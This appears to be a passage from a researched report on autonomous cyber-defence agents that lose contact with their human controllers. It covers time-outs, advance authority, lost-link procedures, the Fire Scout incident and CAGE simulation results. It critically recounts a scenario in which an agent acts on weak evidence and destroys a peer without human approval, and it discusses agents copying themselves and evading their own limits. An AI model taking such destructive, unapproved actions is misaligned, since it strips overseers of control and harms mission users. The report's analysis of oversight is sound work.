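The times are only illustrative. No human acts at any point, which is why De Lucia and colleagues call Blue-17 fully autonomous.

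The control node has 2.78 seconds to answer before Blue-17 turns to its peers, and 9.78 seconds before the time-out. An automated node might answer in time, but a human analyst probably would not, even on a perfect link. A short time-out can therefore remove human control as effectively as jamming.

Blue-17 also takes precautions that may make an answer less likely. It encrypts its question to the control node, splits it into many small pieces, disguises them as ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes. The control node's address changes on a schedule that all the agents know. These measures make it harder for the enemy to intercept the question or find the node. On a poor link, however, losing a few pieces could make the question unreadable.

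### Isolating the suspect

At 12 seconds, Blue-17 traps Red-35 and its communications in a *honeypot*, a decoy system where the defender can watch what an intruder does. It does this because it is not confident that Red-35 is malware. The honeypot contains the possible threat and lets Blue-17 collect more evidence, and Blue-17 can release the software if it turns out to be harmless.

Isolation can still do harm. De Lucia and colleagues warn that a false alarm can block legitimate communication that the mission needs. If the agent put the supply vehicle's steering software in a honeypot for a minute while the vehicle was moving, the vehicle could have an accident that ending the isolation would not undo.

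The scenario also does not fully fit the requirements that De Lucia and colleagues draw from it. They say a fully autonomous agent must be highly confident both that it has detected an attack and that its response is right. As an alternative, they suggest a semi-autonomous agent that contacts the control node and waits for a human analyst when its confidence is low to moderate. Blue-17 has that kind of doubt but acts anyway. Requiring less confidence for isolation than for deletion could reconcile the two.

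### Destroying a peer over one bad signature

Blue-17 is much less careful with Blue-23. Blue-23's reply carries a digital signature, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key and that the receiver can check against the message. The signature fails this check, so Blue-17 rejects the message and concludes that Blue-23 *may* be compromised. In the next step, De Lucia and colleagues treat the compromise as a fact, although no new evidence has arrived. Blue-17 neutralises its peer five seconds after the reply.

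The bad signature is a good reason to ignore the message, but weak evidence that malware controls Blue-23. A signature can fail for harmless reasons, such as an outdated key or damage to the message in transit. An enemy without Blue-23's key may also have sent the message in Blue-23's name, in which case Blue-23 could be healthy. Malware that had taken over Blue-23 might be able to use the key and sign correctly.

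Blue-17 had time to check, because it had isolated Red-35 eleven seconds before the reply came. The link that carried a complete copy of the agent to Blue-23's device at 28.3 seconds could also have carried a request to resend the reply. Blue-17 could have tried Blue-19 or the control node again too, but in the scenario it did none of these things.

The attack on Blue-23 also breaks Kott and colleagues' rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer. The mismatch may exist because the scenario comes from a separately published paper, but a developer who followed both parts of the report would have contradictory instructions.

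Letting an agent repair its peers also creates a danger. Blue-23's device accepts the new copy because Blue-17 can prove its identity cryptographically. If malware took over Blue-17, it might use the same privilege to replace healthy agents with hostile ones.

De Lucia and colleagues recognise the risk of uncontrolled copying and suggest requiring a certain number of nodes to approve before an agent can transfer itself to a new device. They also suggest that an agent that ends up outside its intended network should delete itself. Approval by several nodes would protect against one agent's mistake. An isolated agent could not get that approval without working links, so it would have to stay on its own device, which seems sensible given how drastic a transfer is.

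### When to act without an answer

A simple calculation can show how much confidence an agent needs before it destroys something. It is an illustration offered here and not part of the AICA design. Let:

- q be the probability that the suspicious software is hostile
- D be the damage if the software is hostile and the agent leaves it alone
- C be the damage if the software is harmless and the agent destroys it

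Leaving the software alone has an expected cost of qD, and destroying it has an expected cost of (1 − q)C. Destroying it is therefore better when:

qD > (1 − q)C

Equivalently, q must be greater than C / (C + D). If D is 100 and C is 20, the threshold is 20/120, or about 0.17. The agent should then destroy a program even if it is probably harmless, because losing it would matter little. If C is 400, perhaps because the program helps steer the vehicle, the threshold rises to 400/500, or 0.8, so evidence that justifies deleting a map viewer can fail to justify deleting a steering program.

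Isolation changes the result. Suppose that C is 400, that isolating hostile software still lets through 10 units of damage, and that isolating harmless software costs 20 units in lost service. The expected costs are then:

| Probability that the software is hostile | Leave it alone | Isolate it | Destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 19 | 360 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 15 | 200 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 11 | 40 |
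| 0.99 | 99 | 10.1 | 4 |

Isolation has the lowest expected loss for probabilities between about 0.18 and 0.97. An agent that can isolate suspect software rarely needs to choose between ignoring it and destroying it, as long as the isolation holds and the vehicle can operate without the software for a while.

The same reasoning applies to Blue-23. Suppose that malware controls 1 peer in 100, that half the replies from such a peer have a bad signature, and that 1 reply in 100 from a healthy peer arrives with one too. After one bad signature, the probability that malware controls the peer is:

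(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

That is enough to justify destroying the peer if C is 20, but far too little if C is 400. A second bad reply would raise the probability to about 0.96 if it were independent of the first, but it often wouldn't be, because an outdated key spoils every message in the same way.

The hard part is estimating these values. An agent's estimate of q depends on how well it detects malware, and an enemy may be trying to mislead it. C depends on the mission, which the people at the control node may understand much better than the agent. They can give the agent some of these values, along with limits on what it may do, before contact is lost.

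### How long to wait

The choice between leaving, isolating and destroying assumes that the agent has to decide now. It could also wait a little longer for an answer. Waiting another second pays when:

chance of an answer in that second × loss an answer would avoid > expected damage in that second

An agent might face a program that is as likely to be hostile as harmless, with D at 100 and C at 20. If it cannot isolate the program and must decide alone, its best choice is to destroy it, at an expected loss of 10 units. A person who could tell for certain whether the program was hostile would prevent that loss. If a hostile program would do its damage evenly over 50 seconds, each second of waiting has an even chance of losing 2 units, an expected loss of 1. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above 10% per second, which means that replies must take less than 10 seconds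 on average. If the damage were spread over two hours, waiting would be worthwhile for replies that took up to 24 minutes on average.

Isolating the program slows the damage, so the agent can wait longer for a reply. If isolation cut the damage to a tenth without disrupting harmless software, replies could take 100 seconds on average instead of 10.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the problem of waiting in a much less dangerous setting. The researchers' own group used software agents as office assistants, each working for one person and doing jobs such as rescheduling meetings. An early version learned from experience when to leave a decision to its user, and then waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues sat waiting in meetings because an agent had not received a reply about whether its user was coming.

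The researchers then added a time-out, so that an agent would act if its user had not replied within five minutes. Performance improved, but the time-out forced agents to decide without improving how they decided, and this caused new mistakes in daily use. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered its user for a presentation the user did not want to give.

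Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time-out with a calculation based on how good the person's and the agent's decisions are likely to be, how likely the person is to answer by a given time, and how the harm from delay grows. The agent can also accept some disruption to gain time, for instance by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes. Planning ahead matters because an earlier agent had postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

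In their model, the agent should take a decision back when the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the person decide. Surprisingly, if the chance of an answer stays constant and the cost of delay does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, because the trade-off is the same at every moment.

A time-out therefore needs a reason, such as damage that speeds up. In a battle, silence can be another reason, because it suggests that the link is down. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the link is up and replies take 5 seconds on average, and a 30% chance that it is down for hours. At first, the chance of an answer is about 14% per second. After a little more than 4 seconds of silence, the link is as likely to be down as up, and the chance has fallen to 10% per second. In the example with the 50-second malware, the agent should stop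 waiting at this point. With slower malware it should wait longer on the same link, so one fixed time-out will not suit both.

Under the AICA procedure, silence transfers the decision to the agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, has the opposite default. When a model carries out a task for someone, the two must share an understanding of what it may do, including a shutdown timer. Once the time is up, the model must stop acting until a new scope is confirmed. The timer limits the whole task rather than the wait for one reply, but a model that gets no answer still loses its authority to act when the time runs out.

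Each default suits a different kind of work. A half-finished travel booking usually does little damage while it waits for its owner, so the right-hand side of the waiting rule is close to zero, whereas malware keeps working while the defender waits. Some of OpenAI's other guidance would suit a cyber-defence agent too. OpenAI tells models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, and suggests backing up data and doing a trial run before an irreversible step. If a backup reduced the harm from wrongly deleting a program from 400 to 20, the agent could act when the probability that the program is malware reached 0.17 instead of 0.8.

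### Orders that arrive late

The answer may also come after the agent has stopped waiting. Kott and colleagues' procedure has no step for this. In the 28-second scenario, the only late message comes from a peer and is invalid, so Blue-17 never has to handle a genuine but outdated order.

In 2017, some airline crews received instructions to change altitude hours after the instructions had ceased to apply. Air traffic controllers can send instructions to aircraft over the oceans as text messages. According to NBAA (2017), the US business aviation association, the Iridium satellite network would keep trying to deliver such a message for up to 24 hours.

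*Iridium fault prompts ban by Oceanic ATC* (Selleck, 2017) describes two cases in which an aircraft received a message one flight late. On an Alaska Airlines aircraft, the communications unit failed before the message could get through. When the unit's power was reset on the next flight, the old message appeared as a current instruction, and Selleck understood that the crew had followed it and climbed 1,000 feet. A Hawaiian Airlines aircraft switched to another satellite network before its message arrived, then received it about 23 hours later, when it switched back on its next flight. That crew questioned the instruction and did not climb.

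Authentication alone would not have prevented this, because the instructions were genuine. A signature shows who sent an order and that nobody has altered it, but yesterday's order can still have a valid signature today. An enemy could also record a real order and send it again at a harmful moment. The agent needs to know when the controller sent the order, and preferably which question it answers. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' federation advised crews to be especially careful with an altitude change they had not requested.

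A time stamp showing when an instruction was sent helps only if someone checks it, and sources disagree about whether the crews could see one. NBAA wrote that the messages carried time stamps visible to pilots. Two months later, *Potential CPDLC Message Delivery Latency* (2017), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, warned that crews could not see when a message was sent.

Iridium planned a temporary filter that would drop messages more than 4.5 minutes old. Aircraft can also check messages for delay. ICAO's *CPDLC Uplink Message Latency Monitor Function* (2018), a bulletin from the United Nations aviation agency, describes how controllers over the North Atlantic send each aircraft a maximum acceptable delay. Airbus aircraft automatically reject any message that exceeds it and return an error to the controller. Boeing aircraft show the message to the pilot with a warning that it is late. The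 pilot must then contact the controller by voice and must not act on the message until the controller clarifies it.

An agent with one unreliable link has no separate voice channel, so the Airbus method is easier to copy. The method works fully only if the error message reaches the controller. Otherwise the controller may believe the agent is carrying out an order it has rejected.

Checking the age of messages can also block good orders. A log from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, attributes 15 late-message rejections in 2019 and the first half of 2020 to an incorrect time source on the aircraft. Some came in groups of four, as one would expect when a bad clock makes every message look old. Blue-17 uses both a time stamp and a signature to judge whether a reply is authentic. In aviation, a message that fails the time check leads to a request for clarification or a new message, which would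 have been a better response to Blue-23 than destroying it.

A single age limit does not suit every order. An instruction to climb and permission to delete a program that was running ten minutes ago each apply to one moment. A ban on shutting down the steering computer while the vehicle is moving could remain valid all day. The controller could give each order its own expiry time and state the conditions the order depends on, for example, that the program is still in the sandbox. If those conditions no longer hold, the agent can use the "cannot do" reply in the AICA procedure to explain what has changed.

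How useful a late order is depends on what the agent did while waiting. If it isolated the program, it can still obey an order to delete or release it, but if it deleted the program and kept no backup, an order to leave the program alone comes too late.

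## What can people decide before contact is lost?

People can keep orders from arriving too late by giving them early, together with the conditions under which they apply. *Advance authority* is permission for particular actions, within stated limits, that people give while they can still reach the agent. Before the supply vehicle leaves camp, an analyst might tell its defensive software, "Until 18:00, you may quarantine any program on your own computer that tries to change the radio settings." If the enemy jams the radio at noon, the instruction still applies at 15:00.

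The analyst has more time to think in camp than during an attack. In an afternoon, the analyst can ask an engineer what depends on the steering software, or try a rule in simulation. But the analyst has to guess what the attack will look like, so advance decisions work best when they depend on facts people already know. In the earlier calculation, the harm from wrongly deleting a program (C) and the damage from leaving malware alone (D) depend mostly on the mission, so people can estimate both beforehand. The probability that a particular program is hostile (q) depends on evidence that only the agent will have.

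### Four levels of autonomy

In their part of the Prague workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Benoit LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier proposed a four-level scheme for radio silence. They started from Hourlier's model, in which people save mental effort by anticipating, turning tasks into routines, following ready-made schemas and delegating. The French company Thales had tested the model in a demonstration cockpit. The three called the model the most controversial part of their proposal because human thinking and software processes are only analogous.

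A suspect file on the supply vehicle's steering computer can illustrate all four levels.

*Reflex routines* are the lowest level. The agent starts them by itself and may not report them, and LeBlanc and colleagues presume that the operator cannot override them. On the vehicle, one reflex might be to block any unfamiliar file from running, immediately and without transmitting anything. The analyst knows the agent has this reflex, but may not learn until much later that it blocked a file.

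The next option is a *semi-autonomous routine*, a set procedure that the agent starts when it receives a one-way order. If no order can arrive, the agent follows a known default that depends on its own sensors. Once the file is blocked, the agent could delete, release or quarantine it. The default might be to quarantine the file while the vehicle is moving and delete it when the vehicle is parked. An analyst who can reach the agent may override this default.

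*Collaborative schemas* are plans with decision points that have no default, so the agent cannot pass them without outside information. LeBlanc and colleagues give the example of a missile aimed beyond the horizon, which needs targeting data from a satellite. On the vehicle, the agent might find that the file looks like a steering update, but only headquarters knows whether it issued one that morning. The agent keeps the file in quarantine until headquarters replies, then installs it if headquarters confirms the update or deletes it if headquarters denies it. Because people have written and tested the plan beforehand, the reply can be a single yes or no, which even a badly jammed link might carry.

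At the highest level, *delegation*, the agent reports what it can and cannot do and hands the task to another agent or a person. For example, if the file has damaged the steering computer's built-in software, which the agent cannot repair, the agent passes the repair to an agent on another of the vehicle's computers or to a technician at the next stop.

LeBlanc and colleagues tie all four levels to the emission-control level in force, but don't say which levels apply at each degree of silence. Some of this follows from the communication each level needs. An agent that can neither send nor receive still has its reflexes and defaults. If it can receive, it can also take one-way orders, and it can get past a decision point if headquarters broadcasts the missing information without being asked. It has to transmit to delegate to anyone outside the vehicle.

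Under this scheme, an agent can do less the longer it is out of contact. The AICA procedure has the opposite effect, because the agent decides any question that the control node doesn't answer. People who use the four levels can keep the agent from making a decision alone by making that decision a point in a collaborative schema. They have to choose these decisions carefully, because malware may continue to do damage while the agent waits.

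People should be just as careful about reflexes, because nobody can stop one while contact is lost. An enemy who learns that the agent blocks unfamiliar files could make a file the vehicle needs look unfamiliar, so that the agent blocks it. Someone can unblock a file later, but a reflex that deleted files would do permanent damage each time the enemy triggered it.

### Limits on advance authority

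In another part of the workshop report, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner assess an agent's risk by its *impact*, the unintended harm it could cause, and its *reach*, how far that harm could extend. For a weapon, impact is the damage it can do and reach is its range. They say an agent's reach must not exceed what the mission needs. For example, an agent that defends one vehicle does not need to delete files on the other vehicles in its convoy.

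People can limit an agent's actions by listing what it may do or what it may not do. A list of permissions rules out any action it doesn't mention, while a list of prohibitions allows it. An agent with a list of prohibitions might shut down the brakes because nobody thought to prohibit that. An agent with a list of permissions would leave the brakes alone, but it might also fail to stop a new kind of malware because no permitted action worked against it.

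People can also limit where an agent may act, using a boundary on a map for a vehicle or a list of computers for software. Kott and colleagues' rule limits destructive actions to the agent's own computer. But Blowers and colleagues warn against assuming that an agent on a disconnected device can affect nothing else. Their example is Stuxnet, a worm aimed at one particular target that also reached other systems.

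A time limit can restrict the *duration* of a single measure, such as a quarantine that may last at most ten minutes, or set an *expiry* for the permission itself, perhaps at 18:00 or when contact returns. Both require a reliable clock and a decision about what happens when time runs out. For example, if the agent's authority to quarantine a file ends at 18:00, people need to decide whether the agent should then release the file or keep it in quarantine. Releasing it could restart the attack, so a sensible rule would let the agent maintain a quarantine after its authority expires but not start a new one.

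An agent that checks its own limits may stop doing so if malware takes it over or if learning changes its behaviour. Blowers et al. therefore list restrictions that work from outside the agent, including mechanical governors on a device's range, caps on its resources, and actions that cannot start without a particular input. They also suggest that an agent could destroy itself, and perhaps its device, if anyone changed its rules. But an enemy could then destroy a military vehicle's steering computer by altering one line of the rules.

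For systems that can kill, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar propose in the same report that the lethal and non-lethal parts of the machine be physically separated. The learning system controls only the non-lethal part, and a person or conventional software controls the lethal part. Even a rogue agent then has no connection to the weapon, so it cannot fire it. It could still cause deaths by passing false information to whoever controls the weapon or by driving a ten-tonne vehicle into a crowd. Weapons law also imposes limits.

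Some researchers object to setting limits early, because an agent that learns freely may find solutions people would not have thought of. They would run extensive simulations first and constrain the learning afterwards. Blowers and the others want designers to consider restrictions first, though they concede that a restricted agent may be unable to do its job. The two positions are partly compatible, since an agent can explore freely in simulation while its copy in the field stays within fixed limits.

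### Comparing the fallbacks

People also have to decide what the agent will do when it loses the link. The main fallbacks are to stop, return, continue the approved plan or decide locally.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it fails | Equivalent for a cyber-defence agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A state in which doing nothing is safe | Events continue: fuel runs out, or the enemy finds the vehicle | Make no further changes |
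| Return | A safe destination, navigation, a clear route and enough energy | The route or destination becomes unsafe, or the enemy follows the machine home | Restore the last trusted backup |
| Continue the approved plan | A plan that stays valid without new orders | Circumstances change and nobody can cancel the plan | Finish the clean-up that the controller approved |
| Decide locally | Good sensors, sound planning and knowledge of what matters to the mission | The agent misjudges the situation, or the enemy deceives it | Choose whether to isolate, delete or leave a program |

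Stopping is the simplest fallback to build, but some machines can't do it. A fixed-wing drone can at best fly in circles, which uses fuel.

A machine needs reserve energy to return, and the amount depends on conditions that may change after it leaves. A drone that flies at 100 km/h covers 40 km in 24 minutes in still air, but needs 32 minutes against a 25 km/h headwind. With 30 minutes of battery, it would come down 2.5 km short. Restoring a backup can also fail if the backup already contains malware.

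Instructing an agent to continue its task suits missions in which people expect to lose contact, such as flights under radio silence and space missions that follow command plans from Earth. It also suits work that is dangerous to leave half done, such as a software update on a vehicle's steering computer. But if friendly troops move onto the vehicle's route after contact is lost, nobody can tell it to turn back.

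An agent making decisions locally can take such changes into account if it notices them and understands what they mean for the mission. Limits set in advance are particularly valuable here because they bound the harm even when the agent chooses badly.

People also have to set how long the link must be down before any fallback starts. If outages end at random after 10 seconds on average, a 5-second timer would start the fallback in 61% of them, and a 30-second timer in only 5%. But a drone flying at 30 metres a second would travel 900 metres before the 30-second timer ran out, compared with 150 metres for the 5-second timer. A long timer is therefore more acceptable over open sea than near an airport.

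### Lost-link procedures for uncrewed aircraft

Aviation authorities have turned these choices into procedures. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to US air traffic controllers, defines a link as lost if it fails in either direction.

According to the notice, a lost-link procedure should include at least:

- the route the aircraft will fly
- the points where it will circle
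- its altitudes
- how people will communicate during the event
- places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible

The list combines several fallbacks in a fixed order, none of which requires the aircraft to make its own plan. The aircraft might follow its route to a holding point, circle there in case the link returns, and end the flight at a chosen place if it does not.

The FAA's current instructions for handling a lost link are in *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, part of its standing order to controllers. Operators program the lost-link procedure into the aircraft along with the flight plan, so the procedure can differ between flights. When the link fails, the aircraft may transmit code 7400 through its transponder, the device that identifies it to radar. The controller then looks up the procedure in the aircraft's operating certificate, arranges for the aircraft to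 follow it, and tells a supervisor. If the aircraft departs from the procedure, the controller switches to the rules for emergencies.

Air traffic controllers cannot steer an aircraft that has lost contact. They can only move other traffic out of its way, which requires them to know where it will go. The lost-link procedure therefore directs the aircraft and also lets everyone nearby predict its path. Differences between manufacturers used to make prediction harder, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organisation MITRE. The US standards body RTCA has since written common guidance, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*. The guidance, which becomes official only if the FAA adopts it, resembles the procedures that crewed aircraft follow when their radios fail.

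In wartime the same predictability can be dangerous. An enemy who has watched two drones fly home by the same route can wait along it for the next one, or follow the route to the control station. A transponder code that signals a lost link would also confirm to the enemy that its jamming had worked. Military operators can change the route for each flight and keep it secret, but they still have to share it with their own air defences.

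The first edition of NATO's *STANAG 4671*, a set of airworthiness requirements for military drones, covers critical failures in general. It requires every system to be able to end the flight immediately, carry out a recovery procedure that protects people on the ground, or combine the two. Either the crew or the aircraft may start the recovery procedure. The procedure must work in the worst expected weather, and designers must guard against triggering it by accident. Blowing up the aircraft in flight does not meet the requirement. If the procedure sends the aircraft to a preset site where it is unlikely to kill anyone, the flight manual must state the site's size.

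The UK's Civil Aviation Authority lists the same 7400 code in its *CAP 493 Supplementary Instruction*. International rules are still being introduced. ICAO adopted its first standards for the control link in 2021 and intended them to apply by November 2026, according to a conference document from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The standards cover authentication and protection against replayed orders.

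The rules for operating the aircraft may take longer. ICAO's expert panel approved its remaining rules in March 2026, after 15 years of work (Diotalevi, 2026, *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*). ICAO's Air Navigation Commission then recommended that the operating rules apply only from November 2030. In the United States, the FAA's rule for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

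### The Fire Scout over Maryland

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The helicopter was supposed to return to base if it lost contact, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

A Navy captain put the distance at 23 miles (37 km, or 20 nautical miles), according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). FlightGlobal also gave 20 nautical miles but converted it to 32 km, apparently by treating nautical miles as ordinary miles. The helicopter was flying at 2,000 feet, according to Security Magazine, and came within about 40 miles of Washington. The operators had no contact with it for about 20 minutes, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft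 Flies into Restricted Airspace*. They then switched to another ground control station, restored the link and landed it at a nearby Navy airfield.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedure. The Register, citing Aviation Week, reported that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine and made it abandon the routine. If so, the choice of fallback was reasonable and the fault lay in the changeover from remote control. A safer design would let the routine continue unless the operator sent a specific, authenticated order to cancel it.

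Normal flying would be unlikely to reveal such a fault. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and the Navy spokesman said nothing similar had happened before. But the chance of seeing the fault depends on the number of lost links and their exact timing, not on hours flown. Suppose the fault occurs only if a command arrives within a particular tenth of a second, and operators send a command every 10 seconds. It would then affect about 1 lost link in 100, and the chance of 50 lost links without the fault occurring would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Engineers are much more likely to find the fault if they deliberately send commands during the changeover.

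Other safeguards limited the consequences. The helicopter's transponder signalled that communications were lost, the Navy stayed in touch with the FAA, and the second ground station worked. The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, restricted their operation and developed a software correction. The Register also mentions an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety procedures after its operators lost control. When the operators could not restore contact, a crewed US fighter shot the Reaper down before it could cross the border.

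### Situations nobody foresaw

The Fire Scout's designers had evidently planned for commands and for lost links, but their software could not handle both at once. The number of such combinations grows quickly. If an agent's instructions depend on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the vehicle is moving or has a crew, there are 1,024 possible situations. With 20 conditions there are more than a million, too many for people to consider one at a time.

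Reviewers can still catch some of these problems in advance. Drones may carry a system that steers them away from other aircraft, and under ICAO's new rules it stays active when the link is lost. This is usually sensible, but if a fighter comes to intercept a drone that has lost its link, the drone may automatically dodge the fighter. According to Diotalevi, ICAO set up a task force on interception, which added a warning about this to the rules.

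Instructions that work for one agent can also fail when many agents follow them. Blowers et al. describe network gateways that each reduce their performance when traffic from one source suddenly rises. In an emergency, traffic may rise everywhere, and all the gateways would slow down when people most needed the network.

Even an instruction that fits the situation is useless if the agent fails to recognise it. Blowers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that someone has tricked into identifying pavements as roads. A rule to stay on the road would then send the car among pedestrians.

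Designers can add a catch-all rule, such as "in any other situation, stop", so that the agent always has an instruction. However, they cannot check whether the rule suits situations they have not imagined. The supply vehicle, for example, might stop on a railway crossing.

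## How well can an agent plan and act alone?

An agent that recognised the railway crossing could drive on a little before stopping, even if nobody had written a rule about crossings. It would have to notice where it was, predict what might happen there and think of an alternative. Kott and colleagues divide this kind of work among several parts of their agent, each passing its result to the next.

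### From a changed file to a response

In one of Kott and colleagues' examples, the agent on a vehicle in combat has found that a system file has changed and has detected a radio transmission unlike any it has seen. They use the example only to explain planning, but it can also illustrate the steps before and after.

In *sensing*, the agent gathers data about itself, the computer it defends and the surrounding network. It finds the changed file by computing a hash, a short code that depends on the file's entire contents, and comparing it with the code it stored earlier. Sensing is risky because the agent usually has to request data from the operating system, and malware can intercept the request. Kott and colleagues therefore advise that an agent that must stay hidden should sense only when it needs to, but they warn that this could cut it off from outside orders. Its controller could then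 be unable to reach it even when the radio is working.

In *world state identification*, the agent uses the data to work out what is happening. It compares what it sees with a record of normal behaviour, which should be feasible to compile because most army systems have precisely defined operating limits. A changed file might mean malware or just an update that a technician forgot to record, so the agent can only raise its estimate of the probability that malware is present.

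This picture will have gaps. In a battlefield version of the group's vehicle attack, the agent detects nothing when the malware first arrives or when it takes over the radio. The agent has to infer the infection from unusual connections and, later, from faults in how the vehicle responds.

*Planning* uses two functions. One lists the actions feasible in the present state, and the other predicts the states each action could lead to. For the vehicle in combat, the first function lists three actions: do nothing, switch off a radio, or shut down the whole computer system. The second predicts that switching off the radio may leave a weapon system malfunctioning. The agent then applies both functions to each predicted state, which produces a tree of possible futures.

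The tree grows quickly. With b actions at each step and r possible results of each, a plan of n steps has (b × r)ⁿ paths. Three actions with two results each give 7,776 paths over five steps, and raising the number of actions to 20 gives about 100 million. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent will have to discard most branches without exploring them. They also suggest that a trained neural network could predict future states without building the tree.

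In *action selection*, the agent compares the predicted states with its goals, which may conflict and whose importance may change during the mission. Suppose that it scores each option from 0 to 10 on two goals. In combat, staying able to fight has 80% of the weight and protecting the computers has 20%. When the vehicle is parked at base, the weights are 10% and 90%. The scores here are invented:

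| Option | Protects the computers | Keeps the vehicle able to fight | Total in combat | Total when parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 8 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Switch off the radio | 6 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Shut down the computer system | 9 | 0 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Restore the file from a backup | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The agent should restore the file in combat and shut everything down when parked, although the evidence of malware is the same in both cases. Only the weights differ, and people have to set them. The group's list of options for this example does not include restoring the file, though they suggest it elsewhere for a changed file. Without that option, even an agent that was good at choosing would do nothing in combat.

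*Action execution* carries out the plan in small steps that either finish completely or change nothing. The agent then checks whether the restored file matches the backup and whether the strange transmissions have stopped. If the file matches but the transmissions continue, the malware is probably somewhere else and the agent needs a new plan. Kott and colleagues left the problem of revising a plan midway for later research.

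They listed open problems for every part of the chain, including how to fit a planner into a small, hidden agent and how to show that an agent is fit for service. Their 2019 roadmap allowed eight or nine years for the work. Its first phase was to end with experiments comparing the agent's repair plans with those of experienced human defenders.

### The CAGE challenges

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*). The most used simulator, CybORG, is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions run by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which allied governments share defence research.

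In the first two challenges, one agent defended a small office network. In the third, several agents defended a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that the drones' radio links changed constantly and that the best entries relied on hand-written rules of thumb. The organisers built the fourth challenge specifically to test teams of agents that use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* says they did this because a single agent is limited on a large network.

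TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* sets out the rules. Five agents defend a base that coordinates drone patrols. The attacker starts on a contractor's network that nobody defends, and the defenders can never fully remove it from there. Simulated users work on the network, sometimes trigger false alarms and occasionally let the attacker in by opening a malicious email. The defenders can:

- examine a computer, which takes 2 time steps
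- set up a decoy service (2 steps)
- remove malicious processes (3 steps)
- restore a computer to a known good state, which puts it out of use for 5 steps
- block or allow traffic between zones (1 step)

A defender cannot cancel an action once it has started. The team loses points when users cannot work or when the attacker disrupts a service. The team usually loses 1 to 5 points per failure, but 10 in the zone running the current mission. An entry's score is its average over 100 episodes of 500 steps, and scores closer to zero are better.

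In the challenge, some defenders can send each other messages of only 8 bits, enough for 256 different signals. During a mission, the zone running it disconnects from every other network, but the messages can still pass regardless of the firewall rules. The challenge therefore does not test a defender that has lost all contact. It also has no human controller, so it does not test losing contact with one.

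### Scores, and what a supervisor adds

Two entries with published code have become the standard baselines. KEEP represents the network as a graph of connected objects, and H-MARL Expert has a high-level policy that chooses among more specialised ones. Rice and colleagues reran both and obtained average scores of −191 and −131, close to the published −194 and −130. Chance alone could make two runs of the same KEEP defender on the same 100 episodes differ by 15 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard.

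Rice and colleagues then changed the attacker's behavior. The new attacker had the same actions available, but it gained full control of computers faster, returned to those it already held, and spent more time causing disruption. Both defenders lost about six times as many points as before.

In another test, the researchers added a supervisor script that could see exactly which computers the attacker held and order the defenders to restore them. It could send each defender at most one order every 32 steps.

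| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the changed attacker | Share of the extra loss that the supervisor recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 | 67% |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 | 59% |

The last column suggests how much an agent loses when its link fails. It probably overstates the loss, since no human analyst knows the true state of a network. Against the standard attacker, the same supervisor improved KEEP's score by only about 12 points and made no clear difference to H-MARL's. Outside help was therefore most useful when the attacker behaved unusually, and an enemy has good reason to behave that way.

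The supervisor achieved these results only by waiting until a defender was idle before sending it an order. CybORG discards an order to a busy agent and returns no error. When the supervisor sent its orders immediately, KEEP's agents carried out 61% of them and H-MARL's only 36%, and the share of the loss recovered fell to 49% for KEEP and 14% for H-MARL. Even with perfect communications, a controller could lose most of its influence if the agent neither queued orders nor reported that it had ignored them.

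### Losing contact with other agents

Messages between defending agents help when each agent sees only part of the problem. *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a firewall agent that could see only which parts of the network were blocked. It learned to block an attacker after another agent detected a scan and alerted it. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), defenders that learned to exchange messages outperformed a method without messages in some tests. An agent trained to depend on such alerts would be at a disadvantage if they stopped.

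But messages are not always necessary. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) notes that KEEP did not use them and was still among the best entries in the fourth CAGE challenge.

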